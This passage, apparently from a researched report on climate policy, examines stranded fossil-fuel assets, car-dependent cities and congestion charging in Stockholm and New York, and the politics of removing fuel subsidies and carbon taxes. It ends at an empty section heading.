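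They then worked out the carbon price at which it would pay to retire each kind of equipment early. The price was about $20 a tonne for gas plants, $30 for coal plants and, again, more than $1,000 for cars. The coal figure assumes that the owner waits about 20 years, by which time wind power has become cheaper, so it is not an estimate of the cost of closing a plant in 2015.

The figure for cars is so high because a car costs a lot for the amount it emits. Suppose buying and running a new electric car costs $3,000 a year more than fuelling and maintaining an old petrol car, and avoids two tonnes of emissions a year. The threshold is then $1,500 a tonne. The extra cost of the cleaner model is much smaller for someone who has to buy a new car anyway. Erickson et al. therefore thought it more cost-efficient to get people to buy efficient cars in the first place than to scrap inefficient ones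 early.

Tong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing emissions with the value of the equipment. Power and industrial plants accounted for over three quarters of committed emissions but less than a quarter of the value, about $5 trillion out of $22 trillion. That is roughly 100 kilograms of future carbon dioxide per dollar of equipment, compared with four or five kilograms for transport. Closing these plants early would avoid far more carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of equipment lost than retiring transport equipment early, if affordable replacements exist.

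Erickson et al. also tried to measure institutional support, which Unruh had not done. They divided each technology's 2030 market share in the high-carbon scenario by its share in the low-carbon one. For coal power, this was 44% divided by 23%, a score of 1.9. This is a weak measure, as they partly acknowledge by calling it a simple proxy. It reflects how far the two scenarios differ, and would be the same whether or not an industry had powerful allies.

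### The carbon bubble

If governments enforced a carbon budget, companies could not sell all the fuel they own. In 2011 the think-tank Carbon Tracker reported in *Unburnable Carbon* that burning the world's proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would release about 2,795 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The budget to 2050 for an 80% chance of keeping warming below 2°C was about 565 billion tonnes, so only a fifth of the reserves could be burned. The reserves of the 200 largest listed fossil-fuel companies alone accounted for about 745 billion tonnes. Carbon Tracker argued that investors had valued these companies as if they would sell all of their reserves, and called the excess value a carbon bubble.

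In a 2015 *Nature* paper, Christophe McGlade and Paul Ekins modelled the cheapest way to supply the world's energy up to 2050 while limiting warming to 2°C. In their model, about a third of oil reserves, half of gas reserves and over 80% of coal reserves stayed in the ground. Coal had the largest unused share because it emits the most carbon for the energy it provides and has ready substitutes in electricity generation.

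However, a company could leave most of its reserves in the ground permanently and lose only a small part of its value. Governments own much of the world's fossil fuel, and the unburnable coal is worth far less per tonne of carbon dioxide than oil. Estimating the size of the bubble therefore requires putting a price on what owners would lose.

### Lost capital and lost profit

A stranded asset is one that loses value before the end of its expected life. Researchers measure the loss mainly as either the capital the owner has not yet recovered or the profit the owner expected to make.

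Suppose a power plant cost $1 billion and its owner writes off the cost evenly over 40 years. If the plant closes after 20 years, $500 million of the capital is unrecovered. If it would have earned $30 million a year for another 20 years, the lost profit is $600 million, which has a present value of about $340 million at a discount rate of 6%. Suppose instead that cheap solar power had already wiped out those earnings. Closing the plant would then lose its owner no profit, but the $500 million would still be unrecovered. A study that counts unrecovered capital can therefore attribute to climate policy a loss that competition had already caused.

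Von Dulong's *Concentration of asset owners exposed to power sector stranded assets* (2023) estimates the capital that could be stranded in the power sector. It compares the capacity of the world's fossil-fuel power plants with the amount allowed in an International Energy Agency scenario for 2°C, and treats the excess as stranded. Global Trade Review's *Pursuing warming target could strand US$500bn in power sector assets* reports that almost 2.8 terawatts of capacity would close early, leaving about $500 billion of cost unrecovered.

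Robert Fofrich Navarro and colleagues looked instead at operating income in *Ownership of power plants stranded by climate mitigation*, published in *Nature Sustainability*. According to Tocco's *A $770 Billion Climate Cost Lands on just 25 Power Companies* (2026), they applied carbon prices to 16,438 generators and found stranded assets of about $1.9 trillion on a 1.5°C path and $0.5 trillion on a 2°C path. The 2°C figure matches von Dulong's, but this is weak confirmation because the two studies measured different losses.

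The estimated $1.9 trillion loss to owners depends heavily on the assumption that electricity customers would bear most of the cost of carbon prices. Carbon prices consistent with 1.5°C would add about $18.9 trillion to generator owners' costs, and Fofrich Navarro and colleagues assumed that customers would pay 90% of that, leaving owners with $1.9 trillion. Owners would lose about $0.9 trillion if customers paid 95%, and about $2.8 trillion if customers paid 85%.

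Semieniuk et al. (2022) estimated $1.4 trillion in lost profits from oil and gas production. In their scenario, investors first expect the policies already in force to continue, leading to about 3.5°C of warming, then come to believe that the European Union and East Asian countries will meet their net-zero targets, limiting warming to about 2°C. Because of lower demand and prices, many of the 43,439 production sites in their data would earn less than their owners had expected. The cheapest producers would gain market share, so Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Iran would each lose less than $50 billion, compared with about $300 billion each for the United States and Russia.

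### Who owns the losses

Semieniuk et al. traced the $1.4 trillion through a network of 1.8 million companies to the people and governments who would ultimately bear the losses. About 39% of the losses would occur at sites in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but owners there would bear about 55%. Losses to British companies, for example, would be about nine times the losses at British oil and gas fields. Governments worldwide would bear 34% of the total and individuals more than half, many of them through investment funds. Pension funds would bear $90 billion through direct ownership.

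These figures exclude losses to workers and suppliers. Semieniuk et al. calculate that the lost revenue that would have paid them is on average four times the lost profit. Developing countries that export oil would lose the most revenue relative to the size of their economies, although much of the financial loss would fall on investors elsewhere.

Ownership of power plants is more concentrated. Fofrich Navarro and colleagues find that 25 companies would hold more than $770 billion of the stranded assets on a 1.5°C path, and that state-owned companies would be the most exposed. China would lose about $1 trillion. Von Dulong finds that a single owner holds most of the stranded plant in India, while losses in the United States are spread more evenly. She expects concentrated owners to find it easier to organise against climate policy. But the owners most exposed to losses also tend to own more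 alternative energy, so they would have something to gain from climate policy too.

The choice of policy also affects who loses. A carbon price reduces demand, so producers sell less. A limit on new wells or pipelines makes fuel scarcer, which raises its price and can make existing fields more valuable. Peter Erickson, the lead researcher on the 2015 lock-in study, discusses this effect in Heatmap's *Should Climate Activists Keep Fighting Fossil Fuel Infrastructure?* (2026). Such limits can lower emissions while transferring wealth from consumers to the oil and gas industry.

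*Climate Policy and the Energy Transition* (Sarkis, 2026) models an economy in which fossil energy use can fall at once but clean capacity takes time to build. When limits cover both firms and households, tightening them gradually reduces the welfare loss by 2.26 percentage points compared with imposing them immediately. This favours starting early, because a government that waits has less time to tighten its limits gradually. Companies in the model also respond to climate policy by exploring less, so they spend less on reserves they will never sell.

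### What markets have done since 2011

Coal shares did collapse, but climate policy played little part. Peabody, the largest American coal company, filed for bankruptcy in 2016, and several competitors failed around the same time. Davis and Weber cite an estimate that cheap natural gas explains 92% of the fall in American coal production between 2008 and 2016, and environmental regulation a further 6%. Investors had overvalued coal, as Carbon Tracker suspected, but mostly because they had not foreseen the shale gas boom.

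Oil and gas shares have followed the price of fuel. Energy companies fell from about 12% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in 2011 to less than 3% by the end of 2020, after an oil glut and then the pandemic. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the sector gained about 60% while the index as a whole lost almost a fifth. An investor who sold energy shares in 2011 would have done well for a decade, but if the decline had been a carbon bubble bursting, the shares would not have recovered when fuel became scarce.

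Oil companies and their analysts replied to Carbon Tracker that investors value reserves mainly for their near-term profits. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar of profit in 30 years is worth less than six cents today. A field that earns the same profit every year for 30 years gets about 80% of its value from the first 15, so a ban on burning fuel in the 2040s would barely affect its present price. This is a good answer to the claim that losing four fifths of reserves means losing four fifths of their value. It is less effective against Semieniuk et al., who counted only 15 years of profits and still found a loss of $1.4 trillion. If policy tightened soon, it would threaten the near-term profits that investors value most.

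Investors may also doubt that governments will enforce a carbon budget. In 2014 ExxonMobil told its shareholders it was confident that none of its reserves would become stranded, partly because it thought strict limits on emissions were highly unlikely. So far this has been the better forecast, since governments have let emissions use up most of the 1.5°C budget and the pathways that avoid an overshoot are no longer attainable. Investors who ignored those pathways therefore did not misprice fossil-fuel assets.

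But JPI Climate also reports that the growth of wind and solar power has made the highest-warming scenarios less plausible. The 3.5°C future that Semieniuk et al. attributed to investors now seems to overestimate both warming and oil demand. Semieniuk et al. acknowledge that investors' real expectations are extremely hard to quantify. If share prices already allow for some decline in demand, the remaining loss is smaller than $1.4 trillion.

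Even a crash in share prices would not settle whether there had been a bubble. Suppose a share is worth $100 if governments do little and $40 if they enforce a 2°C budget, and investors put the chance of enforcement at 20%. The fair price is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40, or $88. If enforcement comes, the share loses more than half its value, although its price was right given what anyone knew. To show that there was a bubble, Carbon Tracker would have to show that 20% was too low. The record since 2011 gives little support for that, and a bubble in oil and gas remains unproven. Investors still risk a large loss, which could come from cheaper rivals as well as from government action.

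Selling fossil assets does not necessarily close them. Andonov and Rauh find that private equity firms retire American fossil-fuel plants at about the same rate as established owners do. Some economists also fear a "green paradox", in which owners who expect strict policies rush to use their fuel before those policies take effect. Grant, Hansen and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *A worldwide analysis of stranded fossil fuel assets' impact*, using data on 11,941 power plants between 2009 and 2018. Plants emitted more in countries with more fossil assets at risk, after allowing for the plants' size, age, fuel and earlier emissions.

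The effect was small for any one plant. A 1% increase in assets at risk was associated with 0.05% more emissions. Grant and colleagues attribute the effect to lenient regulators and to long-term contracts that encourage plants to burn fuel they have already bought. They did not observe either factor directly, and a country with large reserves may favour its power plants for reasons unrelated to future climate policy.

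## Cities built around the car

The layout of a city can last for centuries, whereas power plants wear out within a few decades. The layout largely determines how far people have to travel and whether they need a car. A layout that keeps travel and energy use high for generations is a case of spatial lock-in.

### How distance makes cars necessary

Suppose people will spend half an hour getting to work. They can live 7.5 kilometres away if they take a tram that averages 15 kilometres an hour, or 30 kilometres away if they drive a car that averages 60. The car takes them four times as far, so it puts 16 times as much land within reach. Builders put houses on the cheap land at the edge of the city, and shops and employers follow.

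Public transport then struggles to find enough passengers where homes are spread out. A bus stop draws mainly on people within about 500 metres, an area of 79 hectares. At 50 homes per hectare that is about 3,900 homes, and at 10 per hectare it is fewer than 800. If each bus needs the same number of passengers to cover its costs, and the denser neighbourhood has a bus every 10 minutes, the sparser one has a bus every 50 minutes. People who can afford a car buy one, so the operator loses more passengers and cuts the service again.

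Once most voters drive, politicians have good reason to give them roads and parking. Many American cities have required four parking spaces for every 1,000 square feet of shop or office. A space takes up about 330 square feet, including its share of the aisles, so the car park of a one-storey shop covers more ground than the shop. This pushes buildings further apart, which makes walking harder. Drivers with no other way to get to work also resist higher fuel prices, as protests against fuel taxes have shown.

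### Do new roads create traffic?

The best evidence on the first step comes from Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*. They studied interstate highways in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003, and estimated the value of ρ in

ln(distance driven) = constant + ρ × ln(lane-kilometres) + other features of the area

If driving grows in proportion to the amount of road, 10% more road brings 10% more driving, and each lane is as busy as before. Transport researchers call the extra driving induced traffic.

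Planners may build roads where they expect traffic, so a simple comparison cannot show whether roads cause traffic or traffic causes roads. Duranton and Turner therefore used only the differences in road supply that they could predict from maps of the 1947 interstate plan, the railways of 1898, and explorers' routes from 1835 to 1850. Many highways follow old railway lines, but the people who laid track in the 1890s were not responding to traffic in 1983. This method gave a ρ of 1.03, with a margin of error of about 0.2. Two simpler methods gave 0.86 and 1.00.

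Duranton and Turner also estimated where the new traffic came from. Trucks accounted for 19–29% of it, extra driving by residents for 9–39%, people moving to the area for 5–21%, and drivers switching from other roads for at most 10%. Even the upper estimates add up to only 99% of the increase, so there may be a source they missed.

This result covers only traffic on interstates. A 10% larger interstate network raised residents' driving on all roads by only about 1%. New lanes also explain little of the growth in interstate traffic. Between 1983 and 2003, interstate lane-kilometres in the average area grew by 12%, while driving on interstates more than doubled. With a ρ of 1.03, the new lanes alone would have increased that driving by about 13%.

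In Duranton and Turner's study, how busy an area's roads were seemed to have little effect on whether it got more interstates. Voters who drive may still get more parking and wider local streets, but the interstates are poor evidence for the part of the loop in which driving leads to more road building.

Better bus services did not reduce interstate traffic either. When one driver switches to the bus, another takes the space on the road. Too few of the areas had rail systems to test their effect separately. Extra buses may still be worthwhile for the people who ride them.

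### Streets, buildings and density

A car lasts about 15 years, while a house can stand for a century and the street outside may last even longer. Seto and colleagues note that some cities have street patterns hundreds or even thousands of years old. A car owner can decide alone to replace a car, but moving a street means dealing with every property owner along it and with the pipes underneath. Seto and colleagues also cite an estimate that travel on existing roads between existing buildings will add substantially to future emissions, even if countries make ambitious efforts to clean up transport.

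*A century of sprawl in the United States* (Christopher Barrington-Leigh and Adam Millard-Ball, 2015) traces American street networks from 1920 to 2012. It measures connectivity by how many streets meet at each junction, counting one for a dead end, three for a T-junction and four for a crossroads. In a network full of dead ends, two houses that stand back to back can be a kilometre apart by road. New streets were becoming less connected well before most people owned cars, so the car was not the only cause. The trend reversed around 1994, and connectivity had improved by about 9% by 2012. But places that started with poorly connected streets tended to stay that way as they grew.

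Better street plans for new suburbs are also slow to show results. In a 2017 follow-up, the same two researchers estimated that their most ambitious scenario for connected new streets would cut American driving by about 3% over 2015–2050.

Estimates of how much density affects driving vary widely. *Travel and the Built Environment* (Reid Ewing and Robert Cervero, 2010) pooled earlier studies and found that 10% more people per hectare was associated with 0.4% less driving. *Does Compact Development Make People Drive Less?* (Mark Stevens, 2017) put the reduction at 2.2%. For a doubling of density, the first estimate implies about 3% less driving and the second about 14%. Distance from the centre seems to matter more than density. Ewing and Cervero found that living 10% closer to the centre was associated with about 2% less driving.

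These comparisons are also hard to interpret because people choose where to live. Someone who dislikes driving may move to a dense neighbourhood for that reason, and would have driven little anywhere. David Brownstone and Thomas Golob (2009) tried to account for this by modelling Californian households' choice of where to live and how much to drive together. Households in areas with 1,000 fewer homes per square mile drove about 1,200 miles (5%) more a year than otherwise similar households. Stevens's larger figure comes from studies that also corrected for people's choice of home, so the correction does not always shrink the effect. Density probably reduces driving, but by less than a comparison of Manhattan with a Texas suburb would suggest.

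### What a Tube strike showed about habit

*The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems, 2017) studies a two-day strike on the London Underground in February 2014. The strike closed many but not all stations, so some commuters had to find another route while others could travel as usual. Travel-card records showed which routes the same people took before, during and after the strike.

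About 5% of the affected commuters did not go back to their old route after the strike. They could have used the new one at any time, so they had most likely been using a worse route without realising it. The effect was stronger where the Tube map distorts distances most, which suggests poor information was part of the problem. The researchers calculated that these commuters went on to save more time in total than everyone lost during the strike.

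These commuters had a daily reason to find the fastest route, so it is surprising that so many had not. But most went back to their old routes, and those who switched already had a better route available within the same network. A driver in a suburb with one bus an hour could experiment for weeks and still conclude that the car was best. This kind of behavioural lock-in is easy to break only where the city already offers a good alternative.

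### Who gains from car dependence

*The political economy of car dependence* (Giulio Mattioli, Cameron Roberts and colleagues, 2020) argues that five things keep societies dependent on cars: the car industry, road building, urban sprawl, the way cities provide public transport, and a culture that links cars with freedom and status. Because carmakers depend on economies of scale, a fall in sales threatens many jobs at once, which gives governments a reason to step in. During the 2008–09 recession, for example, Germany and the United States paid people to scrap old cars and buy new ones. Developers also gain when a public road raises the value of cheap land at the edge of a city.

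Mattioli and colleagues also argue that decisions in favour of cars are often treated as purely technical. A planner forecasts more traffic and recommends a wider road, and the traffic that then fills it seems to confirm the forecast. Duranton and Turner's results show how this could happen even if everyone acted in good faith.

The argument is based on other people's research and does not measure how much each of the five factors contributes. Many households might well choose a garden and a car even if no industry lobbied for them. The parking rules are better evidence of political influence, because a city would not need to require spaces that developers would have built anyway.

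### Charging drivers in Stockholm and New York

Duranton and Turner concluded that congestion pricing, a charge for driving on busy roads, was the main remaining candidate for reducing congestion. Unlike a new lane or better bus service, the charge also applies to drivers who would otherwise fill the road space it frees.

Stockholm charged cars for crossing a ring around the inner city in a trial from January to July 2006. Traffic across the ring fell by about 20%. Most of the traffic came back when the trial ended, but Maria Börjesson, Jonas Eliasson and colleagues (2012) report in *The Stockholm congestion charges – 5 years on* that it stayed 5–10% below its level before the trial. Some drivers had perhaps formed new habits, as the Tube commuters did. The city made the charge permanent in August 2007, and the reduction of about 20% returned and lasted.

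Just over a third of Stockholm's residents supported the congestion charge before its trial. A narrow majority voted for it in September 2006, and by 2011 support had reached about 70%. Residents had seen less traffic by then, and people also tend to accept whatever arrangement is already in place, which favours free roads before a charge begins and the charge afterwards. Voters in Edinburgh in 2005 and Greater Manchester in 2008, who had no trial, rejected proposed charges by about three to one or more. In Gothenburg, however, 57% voted against the charge in 2014 even though it had been in place for more than a year, and the city kept it anyway.

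In January 2025, New York began charging drivers to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. Most pay $9 at peak times, and 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC, 27 million fewer vehicles* reports that this will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's public transport and collects the toll, counted 27 million fewer vehicles entering the zone in the first year, a fall of 11%. *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* (Nessen, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the MTA put the fall since the toll began at 15%. Other drivers have so far not filled the road space this freed.

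Fewer cars entered the zone, but it is too early to put one number on how much faster traffic moves. The MTA's first evaluation, according to CiTTi Magazine, found speeds in the zone up 4.6% on the year before and morning peak speeds at the crossings up 23%. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) cites early evidence of a 15% increase in speeds in the zone. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) notes that the city's own indicator, based on yellow taxis, has fallen. Before-and-after comparisons include the effects of everything else that changed, but a study using Google Maps data estimates that traffic is faster than it would have been without the toll.

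The effect on emissions is modest. The evaluation found 7.1% less driving within the zone, and the early evidence also indicates that carbon dioxide emissions per kilometre fell 2–3%. If both figures hold for the zone, its traffic emits 9–10% less, but the zone is a small part of the region. Warren (2026) reports in *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds* that the city's health department found little effect on air quality. The department also found no rise in pollution near major highways outside the zone, where opponents had expected diverted traffic.

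The toll nearly failed before it began. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, halted it in June 2024, revived it at a lower price, and then became its most visible defender (Trotter, 2026, *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing*). In February 2025 the federal government tried to withdraw its approval, which a judge ruled unlawful in March 2026 (Katersky and Charalambous, 2026, *Federal judge rules NYC's congestion pricing can continue, ending lengthy legal battle*). In July an appeals court rejected a request from two suburban counties to pause the toll (Uebelacker, 2026, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*).

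The federal government appealed against the March ruling. Its lawyers argued that an agency can simply revoke an earlier approval, according to *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* (Colon, 2026). A week after that article appeared, the government offered other cities $100 million for traffic schemes that could include tolls like New York's.

Opinion in New York seems to have moved in the same direction as in Stockholm. In *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap*, Kessler (2026) says polling flipped almost immediately, and the MTA's chair says even drivers have come to support the toll. Kessler's group supports the toll and the MTA depends on its revenue, so Stockholm's surveys are stronger evidence.

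The toll may also be creating its own lock-in. The MTA has used the revenue to back billions of dollars in bonds for public transport, so a politician who abolished the toll would have to replace that money. American fuel taxes once protected road building in a similar way. But Stockholm and Manhattan were unusually easy places to introduce a charge, because most people could already reach the centre by train or bus. In a suburb without those services, a charge would raise money and anger drivers but remove few cars.

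### What electric cars leave in place

Petrol cars won out over early steam and electric cars, but now that batteries are cheap, electric cars are replacing them. Almost all new cars sold in Norway are electric. A large part of their appeal is that they work with existing street plans and require no new habits except charging. A country can replace most of its cars in 15 to 20 years, much faster than it could rebuild its suburbs.

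Switching to electric cars does not shorten the distances people drive. An electric car uses about 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre, so a household that drives 20,000 kilometres a year needs 4,000 kilowatt-hours, while a household that lives close enough to drive half as far needs 2,000. Until the grid is clean, some of the extra electricity will come from coal or gas. Electric cars also need as much parking as petrol cars and do not help people who cannot drive.

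Electric cars could even add to traffic, because they usually cost less to run. In Duranton and Turner's model, people drive until the money and time spent on another kilometre match its value to them. Cheaper energy reduces the money spent, but the effect may be small on congested roads, where drivers give up more in time than in money. Stockholm met this problem early, when it exempted alternative-fuel cars from its congestion charge even though they take up as much road as other cars. It closed the exemption to new cars in 2009 and ended it in 2012.

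## Fuel subsidies and the backlash against removing them

Many governments hold down the price of petrol, which reduces how much drivers save by switching to electric cars. Some sell fuel for less than it costs to supply, and many more let people burn it without paying for the damage it does. Economists call both subsidies, which is the main reason estimates of the world total range from under $1 trillion to more than $7 trillion a year.

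### What counts as a subsidy

An explicit subsidy is the gap between what fuel costs to supply and what buyers pay for it:

(supply cost − retail price) × quantity sold

For a country that exports oil, the supply cost includes the money it gives up by not selling the fuel abroad. Its government can therefore subsidise petrol heavily without the cost appearing in the budget.

An implicit subsidy is the damage from burning fuel that buyers do not pay for, plus the consumption tax that would normally apply to that amount. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, calculates it for household fuels as

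(damage per litre − fuel tax per litre) × (1 + consumption tax rate) × quantity sold

Suppose a country burns 10 billion litres of petrol a year. Each litre costs 85 cents to supply and sells for 60 cents, so the explicit subsidy is $2.5 billion. Each litre also causes 20 cents of harm through climate change, 10 cents through air pollution and 30 cents through congestion and accidents. With no fuel tax to offset this harm and a consumption tax of 10%, the implicit subsidy is $6.6 billion. If the government instead charged the full supply cost plus a fuel tax of 20 cents, and people bought as much as before, the explicit subsidy would disappear but an implicit subsidy of $4.4 billion would remain.

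*Underpriced and Overused* (Black, Celniak and colleagues, 2025), the source of the IMF's latest totals, puts explicit subsidies at $725 billion in 2024, about half the 2022 peak of $1.4 trillion, and implicit subsidies at $6.7 trillion. The joint IEA and OECD total, which excludes environmental damage, fell from $1,031 billion in 2023 to $916 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Government support for fossil fuels remains high* (2025).

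The two lower figures differ mostly because of tax breaks. If a government halves the sales tax on heating gas, the OECD counts the lost revenue as support. Black and colleagues count a subsidy only if the price falls below the supply cost, which is rare. They point out that under the OECD's approach, a government can shrink its measured subsidy by cutting the normal tax rate, even if the price of fuel stays the same. The joint total is also incomplete because the United States asked the OECD to remove its data, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Fossil fuel subsidy phase-out stalls*.

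Implicit subsidies are more controversial. NCEA, an American energy think-tank, calls them a theoretical exercise that confuses the public (NCEA, 2025). The damage from burning fuel is real, but its dollar value depends on debatable choices. Black and colleagues use $85 for each tonne of carbon dioxide, and halving that would take something like a trillion dollars off the total. They also assign a lower dollar value to reducing the risk of death in poorer countries, so the same pollution counts for less in India than in Japan. Governments could not collect the full $6.7 trillion by charging for the damage, because people would then burn less fuel.

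The larger number is more relevant to the climate, though. Black and colleagues estimate that ending explicit subsidies would cut carbon dioxide emissions in 2035 by 6%, and that charging for the damage as well would cut them by 46%. Coal accounts for most of the difference, because few governments sell it below cost and hardly any charge for the harm it does.

### Why cheap fuel is hard to give up

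Drivers see the benefit of a fuel subsidy every time they fill the tank, but the cost is spread across the budget as higher debt or fewer clinics, and nobody can trace a particular unbuilt clinic to the subsidy. In oil-exporting countries with corrupt governments, cheap petrol may also be the only share of the oil money that people are sure of getting.

Cheap fuel also affects which cars people buy. Black and colleagues estimate that when the price of petrol rises, about a third of the eventual fall in petrol use comes from less driving, and the rest from more efficient cars and electric ones. Most drivers pay the higher price for years before they replace their car with one that uses less petrol or none. People already shopping for a car can respond much faster. CGS's *Accelerating the Transition Away from Fossil Fuels* (2026) reports that electric car sales rose by more than 50% in France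 and Germany, and by 200% in Brazil, in the first month of the 2026 oil crisis.

Most fuel subsidy money goes to people who are not poor. Across 87 countries, Black and colleagues find that the poorest fifth of households receive 8 cents of each dollar of explicit subsidy, while the richest tenth receive about 25 cents. Yet removing a subsidy can hurt the poor more relative to their income. If fuel prices rise by half and households don't cut back, one that earns $2,000 a year and spends $160 of it on fuel loses $80, or 4% of its income. One that earns $20,000 and spends $800 loses $400, or 2%. Dividing the combined $480 equally between them would leave the poorer household $160 better off than before the price rise.

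For that reason, economists recommend replacing subsidies with cash. Britos, Maggi and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Support, Not Subsidies, Can Best Protect People When Inflation Surges*, estimate that protecting poorer families through consumer subsidies can cost three to six times as much as targeted payments. But for cash payments to work, the government has to know who is poor and be able to pay them, and people have to believe the money will come.

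### Nine attempts to raise the price

| Reform | Price change | Compensation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2005 | Petrol up 88%; kerosene nearly tripled | About $10 a month for over 15 million poor households | Kept, though subsidies later grew back |
| Iran, 2010 | Rationed petrol from 1,000 to 4,000 rials a litre | About $45 a month per person, for nearly everyone | Little unrest; inflation later undid much of it |
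| Nigeria, 2012 | Petrol from 65 to about 140 naira a litre | Promises of buses, public works and health care | Cut to 97 naira after two weeks |
| France, 2018 | Planned tax rise of 3 cents a litre on petrol and 6.5 on diesel | Energy vouchers for poor households; grants for cleaner cars | Cancelled before it took effect |
| Ecuador, 2019 | Diesel from $1.04 to about $2.30 a gallon; petrol up by about a quarter | An extra $15 a month for 300,000 families | Reversed within two weeks |
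| Iran, 2019 | Petrol from 10,000 rials a litre to 15,000, or 30,000 above a monthly ration | Monthly payments for 60 million people, starting days later | Kept, after security forces killed hundreds |
| Indonesia, 2022 | Petrol from 7,650 to 10,000 rupiah a litre | About $40 each for some 20 million households | Kept, despite protests |
| Nigeria, 2023 | Petrol from about 190 to over 500 naira a litre | Cash transfers, starting months later | Kept, after a partial relapse |
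| Ecuador, 2025 | Diesel from $1.80 to $2.80 a gallon | Payments to transport operators and farmers; cash for more poor families | Kept, after a month-long strike |

Iran's 2010 reform is the best example of paying people first. The government opened bank accounts for households and deposited the first payments before raising prices, so people could see what they would get in return, but they couldn't withdraw the money until prices rose. Nigeria's government, by contrast, more than doubled the price of petrol on New Year's Day 2012 and promised buses and clinics later. Many Nigerians run petrol generators because the grid is unreliable, so their electricity became more expensive too. A general strike shut down much of the country until the government reversed more than half of the increase.

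Early payment can't be the whole explanation, because Nigeria's 2023 reform lasted without it. President Bola Tinubu announced the end of the subsidy in his inaugural speech, and cash payments came later. The IEA's *How governments can best support consumers during this energy crisis* (2026) reports that 12 million low-income households received digital transfers in 2023, but the government suspended its cash programmes in January 2024 during a corruption inquiry.

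In Ecuador, who received compensation may have mattered more than how much was paid in total. Transport operators began the 2019 strike, and Indigenous organisations then brought tens of thousands of people to the capital. At least eight people died before President Lenín Moreno restored the subsidies. Daniel Noboa, who became president in 2023, raised petrol prices in 2024 and diesel prices in 2025, when he offered transport operators monthly payments of several hundred dollars. Most operators kept working, and the main Indigenous confederation called off its own strike after 31 days. Noboa also declared states of emergency and sent in the army, so it is hard to say how much difference the payments made.

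Whether a reform lasts is a poor measure of whether the public consented to it. Iran's government announced the 2019 increase overnight, shut down the internet for about a week and kept the new price by shooting protesters. Nine cases are also too few to isolate one cause, especially because governments tend to attempt reform when they are short of money and people are already angry.

### How reforms wear away

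Inflation can also undo a reform that the government never reversed. If the government fixes the price of petrol in its own currency and inflation runs at 30% a year, the price loses more than half its real value in three years. The subsidy returns without a vote, and ending it again requires another unpopular decision.

This happened in Iran, where the government's compensation payments cost more than the higher prices brought in, and inflation passed 30% in 2012. By late 2019, before the new increase, a litre of petrol cost 10,000 rials, two and a half times the 2010 price, but in dollars at the market exchange rate the price had fallen from about 40 cents to about 9. The monthly payment of 455,000 rials had shrunk from $45 to about $4, so people had lost most of their compensation by the time the government raised prices again.

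Nigeria's subsidy also returned, but for a shorter time. The naira lost about two thirds of its value in the year after the 2023 reform, while the state oil company held the pump price at a little over 600 naira. This gradually brought the subsidy back, until the company raised the price to around 1,000 naira in late 2024.

Indonesia abolished its petrol subsidy in January 2015, when oil was cheap enough that drivers barely noticed. It then resumed holding prices steady, and by 2022 it had set aside about $34 billion for energy subsidies and compensation to suppliers. A formula that adjusts the pump price to the world price every month would prevent subsidies from returning this way, but governments often suspend such formulas when oil becomes expensive.

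In *Global progress and backsliding on gasoline taxes and subsidies* (2017), Michael Ross, Chad Hazlett and Paasha Mahdavi compared monthly pump prices with supply costs in almost every country, treating a subsidy as a negative tax. Between 2003 and 2015, petrol taxes rose in 83 countries and fell in 46. But the average tax per litre worldwide fell by 13.3%, because petrol use grew faster in countries with low taxes.

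### Carbon taxes that pay people back

French taxes already kept the price of petrol well above its supply cost, so the planned increase would have reduced only an implicit subsidy. It was part of a rise in the carbon tax from €44.60 to €55 a tonne, due in January 2019. The price of diesel had already risen by more than a fifth in a year, mostly because of the oil price, and the government had recently abolished most of its wealth tax. On 17 November 2018, nearly 290,000 people in yellow safety vests blocked roads and roundabouts. Many came from small towns and outer suburbs where people cannot easily get to work without a car. The government dropped the increase in early December, and the carbon tax stayed at €44.60.

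An obvious remedy is to return the money. For *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022), Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed about 3,000 French people on this idea in early 2019. They described a tax that would add 11 cents to the price of a litre of petrol and fund a payment of €110 a year to every adult. A couple would have to buy more than 2,000 litres of petrol a year for the extra cost to exceed their payments, although the tax would also apply to heating fuel.

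Douenne and Fabre calculated that about 70% of households would gain from the plan, but only 14% of respondents expected to, and about one in ten approved of it. Telling people that they would probably gain changed few minds, and opponents were especially likely to dismiss good news. Some people had reason for doubt, since a rural household with an old oil boiler could well lose money. But most who expected to lose were wrong, and Douenne and Fabre found that those who could be persuaded they would not lose became much more willing to accept the tax.

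Real payments might have done more than a survey, and Canada provided a test. From 2019 its federal government charged households for carbon in provinces without an adequate scheme of their own, and returned about 90% of the money. By 2024 the charge was C$80 a tonne, or 17.6 cents on a litre of petrol, and a family of four in Ontario received C$1,120 a year. The parliamentary budget officer found that the average household got back more than it paid directly, although estimates that included effects on wages and investment income were less favourable.

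Canada dropped the charge despite the payments. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) surveyed Canadians before and after the charge began and found that many did not know about the rebate or underestimated it. Telling them the true amount may have widened the divide between the parties. The opposition Conservatives campaigned to "axe the tax". Mark Carney, a Liberal who had long supported carbon pricing, set the rate to zero on his first day as prime minister in March 2025 but kept the separate charge on large industrial emitters.

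In Stockholm, by contrast, support for the congestion charge grew after people had lived with it. Drivers could see emptier roads every morning, while Canadians saw the price of petrol every week and the rebate four times a year, as one line on a bank statement.

### Fuel prices after the closure of Hormuz

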